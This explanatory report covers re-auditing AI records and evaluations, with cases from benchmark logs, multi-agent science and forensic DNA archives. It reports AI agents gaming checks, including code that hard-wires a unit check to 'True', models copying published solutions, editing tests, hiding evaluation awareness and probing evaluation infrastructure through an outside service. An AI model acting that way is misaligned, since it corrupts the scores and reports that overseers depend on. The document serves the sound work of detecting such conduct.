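# Planning AI audits around errors that current detection tools miss

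## What is an error that cannot yet be detected?

AI systems now produce transcripts, research analyses, software, mathematical proofs and the results of tests on other AI systems. People keep much of this material and act on it. Some of it contains errors that nobody has noticed, and some of those errors will be found only when someone invents a better way of checking. Planning AI audits around such errors means deciding what to store now, how to examine it with today's tools, and when to examine it again. Forensic laboratories, anti-doping agencies and art historians have dealt with similar problems for decades.

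A web-scraping project from May 2026 is a small example. Its program visited manufacturers' websites and used a language model to answer 20 questions from the pages. In two experiments, on two manufacturers, the program reported answers to all 20. While validating newer results, one of the project's two researchers found an answer whose stated source began "Prior knowledge of". The model had used its training data to fill a gap in what the page covered.

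In *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026), the researcher could check the older experiments without rerunning them because the project had saved a summary of each run with the reply to every question. In the summaries, the researcher found a different mistake from the one that had prompted the search. The program had counted any reply as an answer, including honest ones such as "not visible on this page". Filtering out replies with similar phrases reduced the counts from 20 to 14 in one experiment and 12 in the other. The researcher then corrected the program and reran both experiments, and each count came out at 18. The new runs probably found more because the faulty count had also been making the scraper stop exploring pages too early.

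### The basic terms

An AI-generated record is anything an AI system produced that people keep and rely on, such as a transcript, report, proof or test result. A latent error is already in a record, but the checks applied so far have not revealed it. Whether an error is latent depends partly on the checks. The scraper's miscount stopped being latent when someone ran a phrase filter over the unchanged files. An error that cannot yet be detected is a latent error that no existing method would expose. A re-audit is a second examination of an old record, usually with a method that did not exist or that nobody used the first time.

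Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a checking method flags, and specificity is the share of sound records that it leaves unflagged. The phrase filter would miss a non-answer whose wording was not on its list, which lowers its sensitivity. It would also remove a good answer that included a listed phrase, which lowers its specificity. Saboia Moreira and Sweet give neither figure, so the error in the 14 and the 12 is unknown.

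Provenance is the documented origin and history of a record, including its sources, the system that made it and later changes. Chain of custody, a term from the law of evidence, is the documentation of who held a piece of evidence, and when, from collection to examination. A company could know which model wrote a report without knowing who had access to the file during two years on a shared drive.

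An error can stay hidden because nobody has looked at the evidence, because no method can read the evidence yet, or because nobody recorded the evidence or somebody destroyed it. The scraper's miscount stayed hidden for the first reason.

### Evidence that nobody has examined

*Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (Hashimoto and Tomai, 2026) describes how nine AI agents, systems that act in steps with tools such as code, analyzed a database of published measurements of thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Twelve of the 100 analyses in the largest experiment predicted zT, the standard measure of how well such a material performs. zT is a property called Z multiplied by the absolute temperature, so it has no unit, while Z has the unit 1/kelvin. The database listed the unit beside each value, but in six of the twelve analyses the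 agents' code stored Z values as zT. For one sample measured at 231 kelvin, the code stored 0.00266 instead of the converted value of about 0.614.

The analyses finished in April 2026, and the agents' own quality checks had let the values through. In one of the six, the code permanently set its unit check to "True", so the check could not reject anything. In October, an AI assistant tracing one of the system's answers back to the data passed the affected averages as correct. A second assistant, working on the same answer without seeing the first trace, noticed the units on 18 October. Hashimoto and Tomai then had all twelve analyses compared with the source data, which revealed 6,391 combinations of sample and temperature with the wrong quantity. Finding the error required no new method, because the unit column had been there from the start.

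Lunar geology has a similar case. Saal et al. (2008) found traces of water in beads of volcanic glass from the Moon, but had to estimate how much water there had been before the eruptions, using a model of how gas escapes from magma. Some lunar crystals contain melt inclusions, specks of magma that the crystals sealed in before reaching the surface. According to Astronomy's *Scientists make lunar watershed discovery*, Thomas Weinreich, an undergraduate at Brown University, searched for such inclusions and found them, which let the team measure the earlier water content directly. The team already had an instrument good enough for this measurement, but could not make it until someone searched for the inclusions.

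### Evidence that no method can read yet

The water in the glass beads is an example of evidence that could not be detected until instruments improved. The beads came from the Apollo 15 and 17 missions and had been in storage since the early 1970s. Their water concentration was below 50 parts per million, too low for less sensitive ion probes to detect, according to Science News' *Lunar liquid*. Earth Magazine's *Beads of water on the moon* reports that Larry Taylor, a geochemist at the University of Tennessee, had tried to identify water in similar beads more than a decade before Saal et al.'s work. Saal et al. used an improved form of secondary ion mass spectrometry, which knocks particles off a sample with a beam of ions and weighs them. Its detection limits were up to a hundred times lower than those of older techniques.

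Something close to this has happened with training data for language models. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a trait such as a fondness for cats generates data with no visible connection to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can pick up the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for a way to recover the trait from the data. Their teacher had received its trait through a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a model's input, so they searched for the prompt that would make the model most likely to produce the stored numbers.

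Their method, SALVE, first finds that prompt as a block of numerical vectors, which gradient descent can adjust but people cannot read. It then has the same model put the vectors into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that best account for the data. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. Seven older techniques and variants each scored 0 out of 20, and the 2025 method that SALVE builds on scored 17. An auditor who ran the usual tools on these number sequences in 2024 would probably have reported no problems.

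There is still no finished method for reading whether a model knew it was being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Testers usually look for remarks in the model's written reasoning, but these can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone reading only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

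The missing evidence may lie in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. To test whether current methods can read it there, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods to the activations from before the symbol appeared, without using any information about what the symbol meant. The best version of each family reached a median score of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers regard this as an easy setting in several respects, since their model reacts mostly to conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions.

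Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fourth approach, which that comparison did not include. One copy of a model turns an activation into a sentence, a second copy rebuilds the activation from the sentence alone, and training rewards a close match. The sentences contained signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and in under 1% of real conversations. We would expect a difference in this direction if the sentences reflect real test awareness. But Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong and sometimes include details that were never in the text, so one sentence about one transcript is weak evidence for now.

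### Evidence that is gone

The thermoelectric project also has gaps that further inspection cannot fill. For 81 of its 100 analyses, the agents saved no usable file of individual predictions from which to recompute the reported accuracy. Among the analyses Hashimoto and Tomai could check this way, 13 matched their reported score and five gave a different one. Retraining can sometimes make up for a missing file. For six analyses, they reran the saved training scripts and reproduced the reported scores to four decimal places. Other missing information cannot be recovered. Late in the series, one agent wrote in a planning document that the system would predict zT instead of the quantity it had predicted until then, and no file records why. A fresh run could produce a plausible reason for the switch, but it would not recover the original one. Nor can anyone establish which version of the model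 every agent was running.

The 2008 team inferred that about 95% of the water in the glass beads had escaped during the eruptions, because its concentration falls from the centre of a bead to its rim, Science News reported. The best estimate for the original amount was 750 parts per million, but Earth Magazine noted that it could be as low as 250. Better instruments will not find the escaped water in the beads. The melt inclusions provided the missing evidence only because crystals had happened to seal in a separate sample of the magma.

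Keeping a record lets auditors examine it again later. This is useful if the record contains the evidence, whether the right method already exists or is twenty years away. If the agents never wrote down a reason, keeping the rest of the record for longer will not recover it. The only remedy is to record more at the time, or to hope that a second copy of the evidence survives somewhere else.

### Errors in records and errors in judgements

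A wrong sentence in a transcript is an error in a record, and an auditor can check it against the audio, just as the thermoelectric values could be checked against the database and its units. An error in a judgement about a system is harder to identify, because every line of the record may be accurate. The usual example is a test score that does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure.

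*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how correct results can lead to wrong conclusions on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. An agent may pass a bug-fixing task because it understood the bug, or because it copied the repair from the project's version history. The repaired program works either way, so "pass" is correct, but it is a mistake to treat the pass as proof of skill. Scores can also understate ability, for instance when a missing tool stops a capable agent. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs a clear statement of what the test was meant to measure and the log, the stored step-by-step record of the system's inputs, actions and outputs. A similar error can occur when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so, because the transcript can be accurate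 while the conclusion about the model's everyday behaviour is false.

Errors in a record and errors in the judgements based on it can occur separately. In the scraper project, the reply "not visible on this page" may well have been true, and the error was counting such replies as answers. The claim of full coverage was wrong, but the broader finding that one set of questions worked for both manufacturers still held, with 18 answers each. In the thermoelectric project, the stored values were wrong, and this affected some conclusions much more than others. When Hashimoto and Tomai removed the bad rows and retrained, the main accuracy scores, on which 1 is a perfect fit, changed by between −0.0009 and +0.0254. In one analysis, though, the apparent advantage of nanostructured over ordinary iron-silicon materials dropped from 69.3% to 35.5%. An auditor who finds an error in a record still has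 to work out which judgements depended on it.

### Choosing what to keep before the method exists

People decide what to keep from an AI system's work when the work is finished, storage runs short, or a rule sets a deletion deadline. The method that would expose an error may be years away, and nobody yet knows what input it will need.

The audits described so far needed different records. The scraper audit depended on the wording of each reply. If the project had kept only its totals, the result of 20 out of 20 would have stood. The unit audit depended on a copy of the source database from 12 February 2026. SALVE needs model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it works out the prompt by running the stored data through the model and adjusting its estimate. An archive of only the number sequences would not be enough. The main experiments used the model that had generated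 the data, although Hu and colleagues also recovered traits with a different model when the data came from an existing collection.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), published a month after SALVE, describes another way to find an unknown hidden trait. Egan and colleagues train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights move each time. The trait should push the weights in much the same way whatever the dataset, while the effect of ordinary skills varies with the task. They therefore divide the average movement in each direction by how much that movement varies between datasets, to find the most consistent push. This requires more than one dataset, because a single dataset gives no variation to measure. An archivist who had kept only the base model and one suspicious-looking dataset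 could have used Hu and colleagues' method but not this one.

Whether auditors can detect test awareness later also depends on what people keep. Few people store activations, but anyone with the model weights and the exact text can in principle recompute them. As long as both survive, auditors could still apply a better method of reading activations to a test from 2026. They lose that evidence if the developer deletes the weights and nobody saved the activations.

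The people who keep an archive often cannot tell in advance whether it holds anything worth waiting for. Before 2008, the curators of the lunar glass could not have known whether the beads held any water. Laboratories that kept forensic swabs before DNA profiling existed were in much the same position.

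## Which errors in AI evaluations were found only after the tests were run?

Since 2025, several organisations that test AI agents have gone back through old test logs and found scores that were wrong. Some scores were too high because agents had bypassed the task instead of doing it. Others were too low because the task, the grader or the surrounding software had a fault. Most of the evidence had been in the logs since the tests were run, but few people had read it. A single log can run to dozens of pages, and one round of testing can produce thousands of logs. Language models can now read that much text, which made most of these searches practical.

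### How an agent benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is typical. Each task comes from a fault that someone reported in an open-source Python project and its developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The grader, here a program, then runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other checks that the repair has not broken anything else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent passes a task only if every test passes. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

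A run can involve thousands of actions, but its score is only a 1 or a 0. An agent that copies a repair gets the same score as one that works out its own, and an agent that refuses to start gets the same score as one that lacks the skill.

The score also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop that let a language model act as an agent, and a fault there counts against the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined logs from three benchmarks and found that agents had met at least one obstacle of this sort, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents often recover from them.

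### Passes that the agents had not earned

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched logs from its own earlier tests for evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the findings that November, use this term for cases where a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it was implemented. The definition concerns whether the score is valid, so a model can meet it without intending to deceive.

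CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used language models to review them, following the procedure described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each reviewer model received the log, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known shortcuts for that benchmark, with examples of what should and should not count. It returned the categories that applied, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI combined the results from three reviewer models and reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People checked every successful case before CAISI published it.

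The rubric took several rounds to write. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with reviewer models that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and then reduce the false alarms by hand. Staff also looked at cases where the models disagreed, because these tended to expose unclear rules. The models became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions, particularly on security puzzles, where the answer can be hidden in so many places that a legitimate discovery looks much like a leak. CAISI's search would therefore have been weaker if its archive had held the logs without the solutions.

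The search covered three benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which competitors must find a secret string. In CVE-Bench, the agent must exploit a particular known software flaw. CAISI uses a non-public version of this benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent passed | Successful cases | Share of logs, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found a published solution online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
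| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without repairing the fault | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | 15 | Produced the required effect without using the specified flaw | Several tasks, by models including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

The shares in the first three rows are too small to change a score much. For CVE-Bench, the share is nearly one log in twenty, and several models had found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests faults in those tasks more than a habit of one model. The shares are a poor basis for ranking models. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so the benchmarks differ in which models they cover and how many attempts each model made.

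CAISI also warns that false negatives remain possible. The human check removed false alarms from the published counts, but it could not add cases that the reviewer models had missed. It therefore improved the search's specificity, but the sensitivity is still unknown.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model in the Cybench comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and none of the guesses worked. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before running them. Since these attempts didn't change the scores, nobody would have learned of them from the results alone. They do give an evaluator some idea of which scores would rise if a future grader had weaker safeguards.

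CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software, while other evaluators ran it offline. CAISI discovered the difference by reading logs that those evaluators had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred setting. It has since moved its coding tests fully offline. Public logs had already helped with another SWE-bench problem. After users discovered that agents could find later code in a project's stored version history, other people could use the published logs to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard.

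Kapoor and colleagues found a different kind of leak in the runs for their leaderboard, which covered 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. One benchmark, τ-bench Airline, tests agents on airline customer service. Its official repository includes a ready-made agent whose prompt contains worked examples, and some of these were actual tasks from the benchmark. The team discovered this through automated log analysis after finishing the runs and excluded that agent's results. Anyone else who had used the same agent would have had the same problem.

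### Failures that were not the agents' fault

τ-bench Airline also had errors that lowered scores. Each task puts the agent in a conversation with a simulated customer, played by a language model. The agent has to look up bookings in a database, follow a written policy and make the right changes, and the grader compares its actions with an answer key. Researchers usually report a strict measure written pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on every task would score only about 33% on pass^5, since 0.8 multiplied by itself five times is 0.33.

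Kirgis and colleagues re-audited this benchmark in May 2026, using logs from 13 models. They started with tasks on which fewer than 5% of all attempts had succeeded and tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often. Failures by more capable models can point to a faulty answer key, because these models should follow the written policy more closely and would be marked wrong if the key contradicts it. The researchers used these cases to write a rubric for distinguishing agent mistakes from benchmark errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

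Twenty-five of the 50 tasks turned out to have flaws. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a passenger whose name did not match the booking or a grader that rejected correct actions because the data types did not match. Removing the flawed tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

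The researchers removed exactly half the tasks, so the average on the flawed half was 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%. Hardly any agent could pass those tasks reliably. The 40.0% is the score on the 25 remaining tasks, and nobody knows what the agents would have scored on repaired versions of the others. The rubric also applied only to failed runs, so the audit would have kept any task on which the grader accepted a wrong answer. Correcting such a task would lower the average.

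Even on the 25 sound tasks, models with similar scores could behave differently. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a more basic problem the year before, in a case study of security tests. It examined 6,390 logs from nine anonymised models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. The team plotted the log lengths and noticed that about 30% of the logs from one model, B4, were close to 800 messages long. In these logs, 95% of B4's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had usually entered the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, and the grader had marked each one wrong.

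UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is arguably worse than one that is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Someone who gets past the model's refusals may be able to use an ability that the test failed to measure.

Graders can also reject good answers because of bugs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, uses a set of software tasks called HCAST. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in HCAST's scoring led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They also report that Claude Opus 4.5 was underestimated by 17% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, because the grader allowed too narrow a range for numerical answers.

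Sometimes two parts of an evaluation each work as designed, but their instructions conflict. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. A scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used told agents to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models therefore wrote an explanation of why they were not answering, and the grader treated it as an answer, which lowered the models' accuracy. The web scraper in the previous section made the same error, but in that case it raised the count of answers.

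### An error in the arithmetic

METR's best-known result is the time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR runs a model several times on each of about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half.

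The program that fitted this curve should have chosen the h and β that made the observed results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, it also mistakenly subtracted a penalty equal to the square of β, which favoured small values of β and made the curves too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the set, a flatter curve falls to one half at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Estimates for weak models tended to be too short. The correction shortened the published horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

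No log of a run would have revealed this error, because every pass and failure could be recorded correctly while the curve fitted to them was wrong. The error was easy to fix because METR had kept the results and could refit the curve without running any model again. The dated list of updates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in one line but omits the size of the change, which appeared in a separate post on 20 March.

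An earlier revision, in January 2026, was harder because it changed the tasks, which meant new runs were needed. METR added 73 tasks to the set, removed 15 and updated 53. The removed and updated tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to game or had scoring errors. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them under the old set, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, so they do not measure how wrong the old tasks were.

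METR now looks for shortcuts before it publishes. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others, and several people decide whether to change a score. This process caught many shortcuts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but METR does not consider any of the resulting time horizon estimates robust. When METR counted the attempts to cheat as failures, which is its standard rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

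The log of such a run records what the model did, but METR would need to know what the model would have done without the shortcut. A model that cheats on a ten-hour task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. A new run with the loophole closed might settle this if the model is still available, but a better method of reading the old log may never do so.

### SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can have both broken tests and shortcuts, and SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example. OpenAI created it in 2024 as a cleaned version of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three to a problem, and kept 500. The industry then used those 500 as a standard measure of coding ability for well over a year.

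OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in February 2026, when progress on it had slowed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description did not. For example, one test imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. Another 18.8% tested for features that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

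These percentages come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% rate does not necessarily apply to the other 362. Some of those are probably faulty too, and the engineers may have been less likely to notice a test that is too lenient, because a model that benefits from one tends to pass.

The second fault raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers can easily include them in a model's training data by accident. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. The broken tests had provided an early clue, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that an agent would have had little chance of guessing from the description,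 but the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software release in which that parameter appeared.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers stop too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports independent runs of the benchmark, is now labeled "Flawed".

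There is no good reason to assume that the two errors roughly cancel, because the effect of memorised solutions depends on each company's training data and the effect of a broken test depends on how a model writes its code. Correcting an old score would require separate estimates of both effects for that model, and nobody has made them for most of the scores published between 2024 and 2026.

### How much the reviewers miss

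All these searches depended on a person or a language model noticing that something was wrong. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied two agents at Amazon that answer questions about supply chains by writing database queries. A domain expert for each agent had labelled that agent's share of 72 stored cases. AI evaluators then flagged some of the cases that had passed, and the human reviewer rechecked them and changed nine labels from pass to fail.

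Five of the nine cases the reviewer missed contained a query that ran without error and returned correct results but selected data in a way that broke the system's rules. In the other four, the agent had misread the direction of a calibration figure and described forecasts as "well-calibrated" when they were consistently biased. The reviewer did not know this measure well and accepted the agent's explanation. Zhang and colleagues put the reviewer's miss rate at 12.5% (nine of 72 cases). But only 33 of the cases contained any failure, so the reviewer could have missed as many as 27% of the failing cases.

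The researchers acknowledge some circularity, since they used the corrected labels to grade the same evaluators that had prompted the corrections. Without those nine cases, the best evaluator's sensitivity falls only from 0.91 to 0.88, so the comparison still holds. However, a case that both the person and the AI evaluators wrongly passed would still count as a pass, and the study has no way to find it.

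In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its security tests had attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The tests covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI also tested its AI monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how often the monitor missed one. That estimate covers only the kinds of cheating that people had spotted, and UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

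Two easier ways of finding the cheating worked poorly. When the researchers asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, the models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was not enough either, because it often contained nothing about the action in question. An archive of only the final answers and the reasoning would therefore have lost much of the evidence, which was in the record of actions.

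UK AISI says that people review the logs behind all its published capability results and that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. In one incident, the team had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model kept looking for another way in. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a results sheet would have shown only a failure on a hard task.

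### Would better benchmarks make log review unnecessary?

Most of these errors came from faults in a benchmark or its software. Kirgis and colleagues argue that repairing benchmarks does not remove the need to check logs, because even very careful evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and success becomes harder to define. They agree that repairs would be enough in theory, since a pass would mean what it appears to mean if the tasks were clear, the graders accurate and the loopholes closed.

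The record so far mostly supports the reply. SWE-bench Verified was itself the better benchmark, with three experts reviewing every problem, and it still had dozens of faulty tests. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which it says is less contaminated but not perfect. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that Datacurve found SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so these figures need independent confirmation.

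CAISI's results provide another reason to doubt that a benchmark can ever be finished. The comparison included many older models, but only GPT-5 and o3 had passed Cybench tasks by finding published solutions. The loophole had existed for some time before a model could use it, so an evaluator who checked the benchmark thoroughly with 2024 models could have found no case of a model using it and declared the benchmark sound.

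The objection has some force. Once CAISI takes its coding tests offline, agents can't look up fixes on the internet. Taking the tests offline is more dependable than relying on a reviewer to notice each lookup. A new version of CVE-Bench closes several of the benchmark's loopholes. Changes like these reduce the amount of log review that future tests need. But they don't correct scores that people have already published and used, and evaluators usually learn what to change by reading logs.

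Log review may have the same weakness as the benchmarks. If a language model reads the logs, someone has to check its work, and perhaps that check as well. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still be fairly good at reviewing logs. Their results suggest that models are fairly good at finding faults but flag too many tasks. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed airline tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers judged sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Human reviewers don't fully agree on such cases either. A separate manual review at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, only 20 of which were on the researchers' list.

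## What has re-testing of old forensic evidence shown?

The people who reviewed AI test logs in 2025 and 2026 were mostly looking for faults that a patient reader could have found on the day of the test. Forensic scientists have faced the harder problem of evidence that was stored for decades before any method could read it. The fullest example comes from Virginia, which in 2001 began commissioning DNA tests on scraps of evidence that its crime laboratory had filed away in the 1970s and 1980s, before forensic DNA testing was available there. The tests led to 13 exonerations and let researchers estimate how often Virginia's courts had convicted the wrong person, which very few archives make possible.

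### The swabs in the files

Mary Jane Burton worked at the laboratory from 1973 to 1988 as a serologist, a scientist who tests blood and other body fluids. The usual test was ABO typing, which sorts a sample into one of four blood groups. According to *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012), about 45% of people have type O and 41% have type A, so a match between a stain and a suspect was weak evidence.

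Laboratory staff normally returned evidence to the police after testing, and the authorities destroyed it a few years later except in death penalty cases. Burton kept a little of it. She cut the tip off each swab, or a snippet from the stained cloth, and taped it to her worksheet. Deanne Dabbs, who trained under her in 1977, said in the Los Angeles Times' *She Taped Their Innocence Inside Her Crime Lab Files* that Burton liked to have something physical to show the jury, though some people later supposed that she had foreseen better tests.

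One of those worksheets came from the case of Marvin Anderson, who was 18 when a jury convicted him of a 1982 rape. The victim had identified him. Burton testified that her tests could not help either side, because the victim's blood type, AB, masked the attacker's in the mixed sample. Anderson was sentenced to 210 years and spent 15 in prison before he was paroled in 1997. By then he knew that DNA could clear him, but he had heard that the evidence was lost or destroyed.

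In January 2001, the Innocence Project, a legal clinic in New York, asked the laboratory for Anderson's file, hoping to learn where the evidence had gone. The laboratory's director, Paul Ferrara, found the tip of a swab taped to a page in the file. DNA testing excluded Anderson, and the governor pardoned him in August 2002. The saved samples also implicated another man, who was already in prison for other crimes, and a court convicted him in 2003.

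Burton had learned nothing about the attacker from that swab in 1982. If the laboratory had kept only the samples that gave an informative blood type, it would have thrown away the one that cleared Anderson.

The delay may even have helped. The first forensic DNA method, from the mid-1980s, needed large amounts of intact DNA, whereas the method that replaced it in the 1990s copies the DNA many times before reading it. Burton's clippings were tiny, and her blood tests had probably already removed some of the DNA. Trying the earlier method on a clipping might have used up the sample and revealed nothing. Testing a stored digital log doesn't use it up, so an auditor can try a weak method on it and still apply a better one later.

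### Opening every file

By 2004, DNA from the same archive had cleared two more men, Julius Ruffin and Arthur Whitfield. Virginia's governor, Mark Warner, then ordered a check of a random 10% of the laboratory's serology files. Tests in 31 cases from that sample led to three more exonerations, according to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Virginia Post-Conviction DNA Testing Program and Notification Project* (2019). In December 2005, Warner extended the search to all the files.

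Staff had to check about 534,000 files one at a time for material that a laboratory could test. They found it in 3,051, fewer than 1%. Of these, 2,204 named at least one suspect, and 860 had led to a conviction for a felony against a person. A private laboratory did most of the DNA testing between 2007 and 2009, though some re-testing continued until 2017.

The state's current review of Burton's work, presented by its senior methodologist, Arrington (2026), in *Mary Jane Burton*, counts 11 exonerated people, compared with 13 in the DNA project. The current review covers only cases in which Burton herself was the examiner, while the DNA project also included evidence kept by other serologists, some of whom Burton had trained. This difference probably accounts for the other two people, although this explanation appears in neither document.

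The archive probably contains more than 13 wrongful convictions, because an exoneration requires a legal decision as well as a laboratory result, and usually somebody has to ask for it. In *Virginia Felons Notified of Possible Exculpatory DNA Evidence*, Hunter reports that the state's Forensic Science Board voted 6 to 5 in January 2008 against telling convicted people that evidence from their cases had been found. The legislature required notification later that year. By then, many of the convictions were thirty years old. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Overview* (2020) lists 969 people entitled to a notice, of whom 436 received one, 280 had died and 253 could not be found.

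### Why the estimate is 8% or 15%

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, used the DNA results to estimate how common wrongful convictions had been. Roman and colleagues studied 634 homicide and sexual assault cases, which had produced 715 convictions because some cases had several defendants. Only 23 of the 293 convictions for homicide without sexual assault gave a usable DNA result, too few to support an estimate, so the researchers focused on the 422 convictions that involved a sexual assault.

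| DNA result | Convictions |
|---|---|
| No conclusion possible | 195 |
| Pointed to the convicted person | 187 |
| Excluded the convicted person, but the context made this insufficient | 7 |
| Excluded the convicted person and supported exoneration | 33 |
| Total | 422 |

The 33 are 8% of all 422 convictions and 15% of the 227 with a usable result. Roman and colleagues report both figures and describe every available way of calculating the rate as unsatisfactory.

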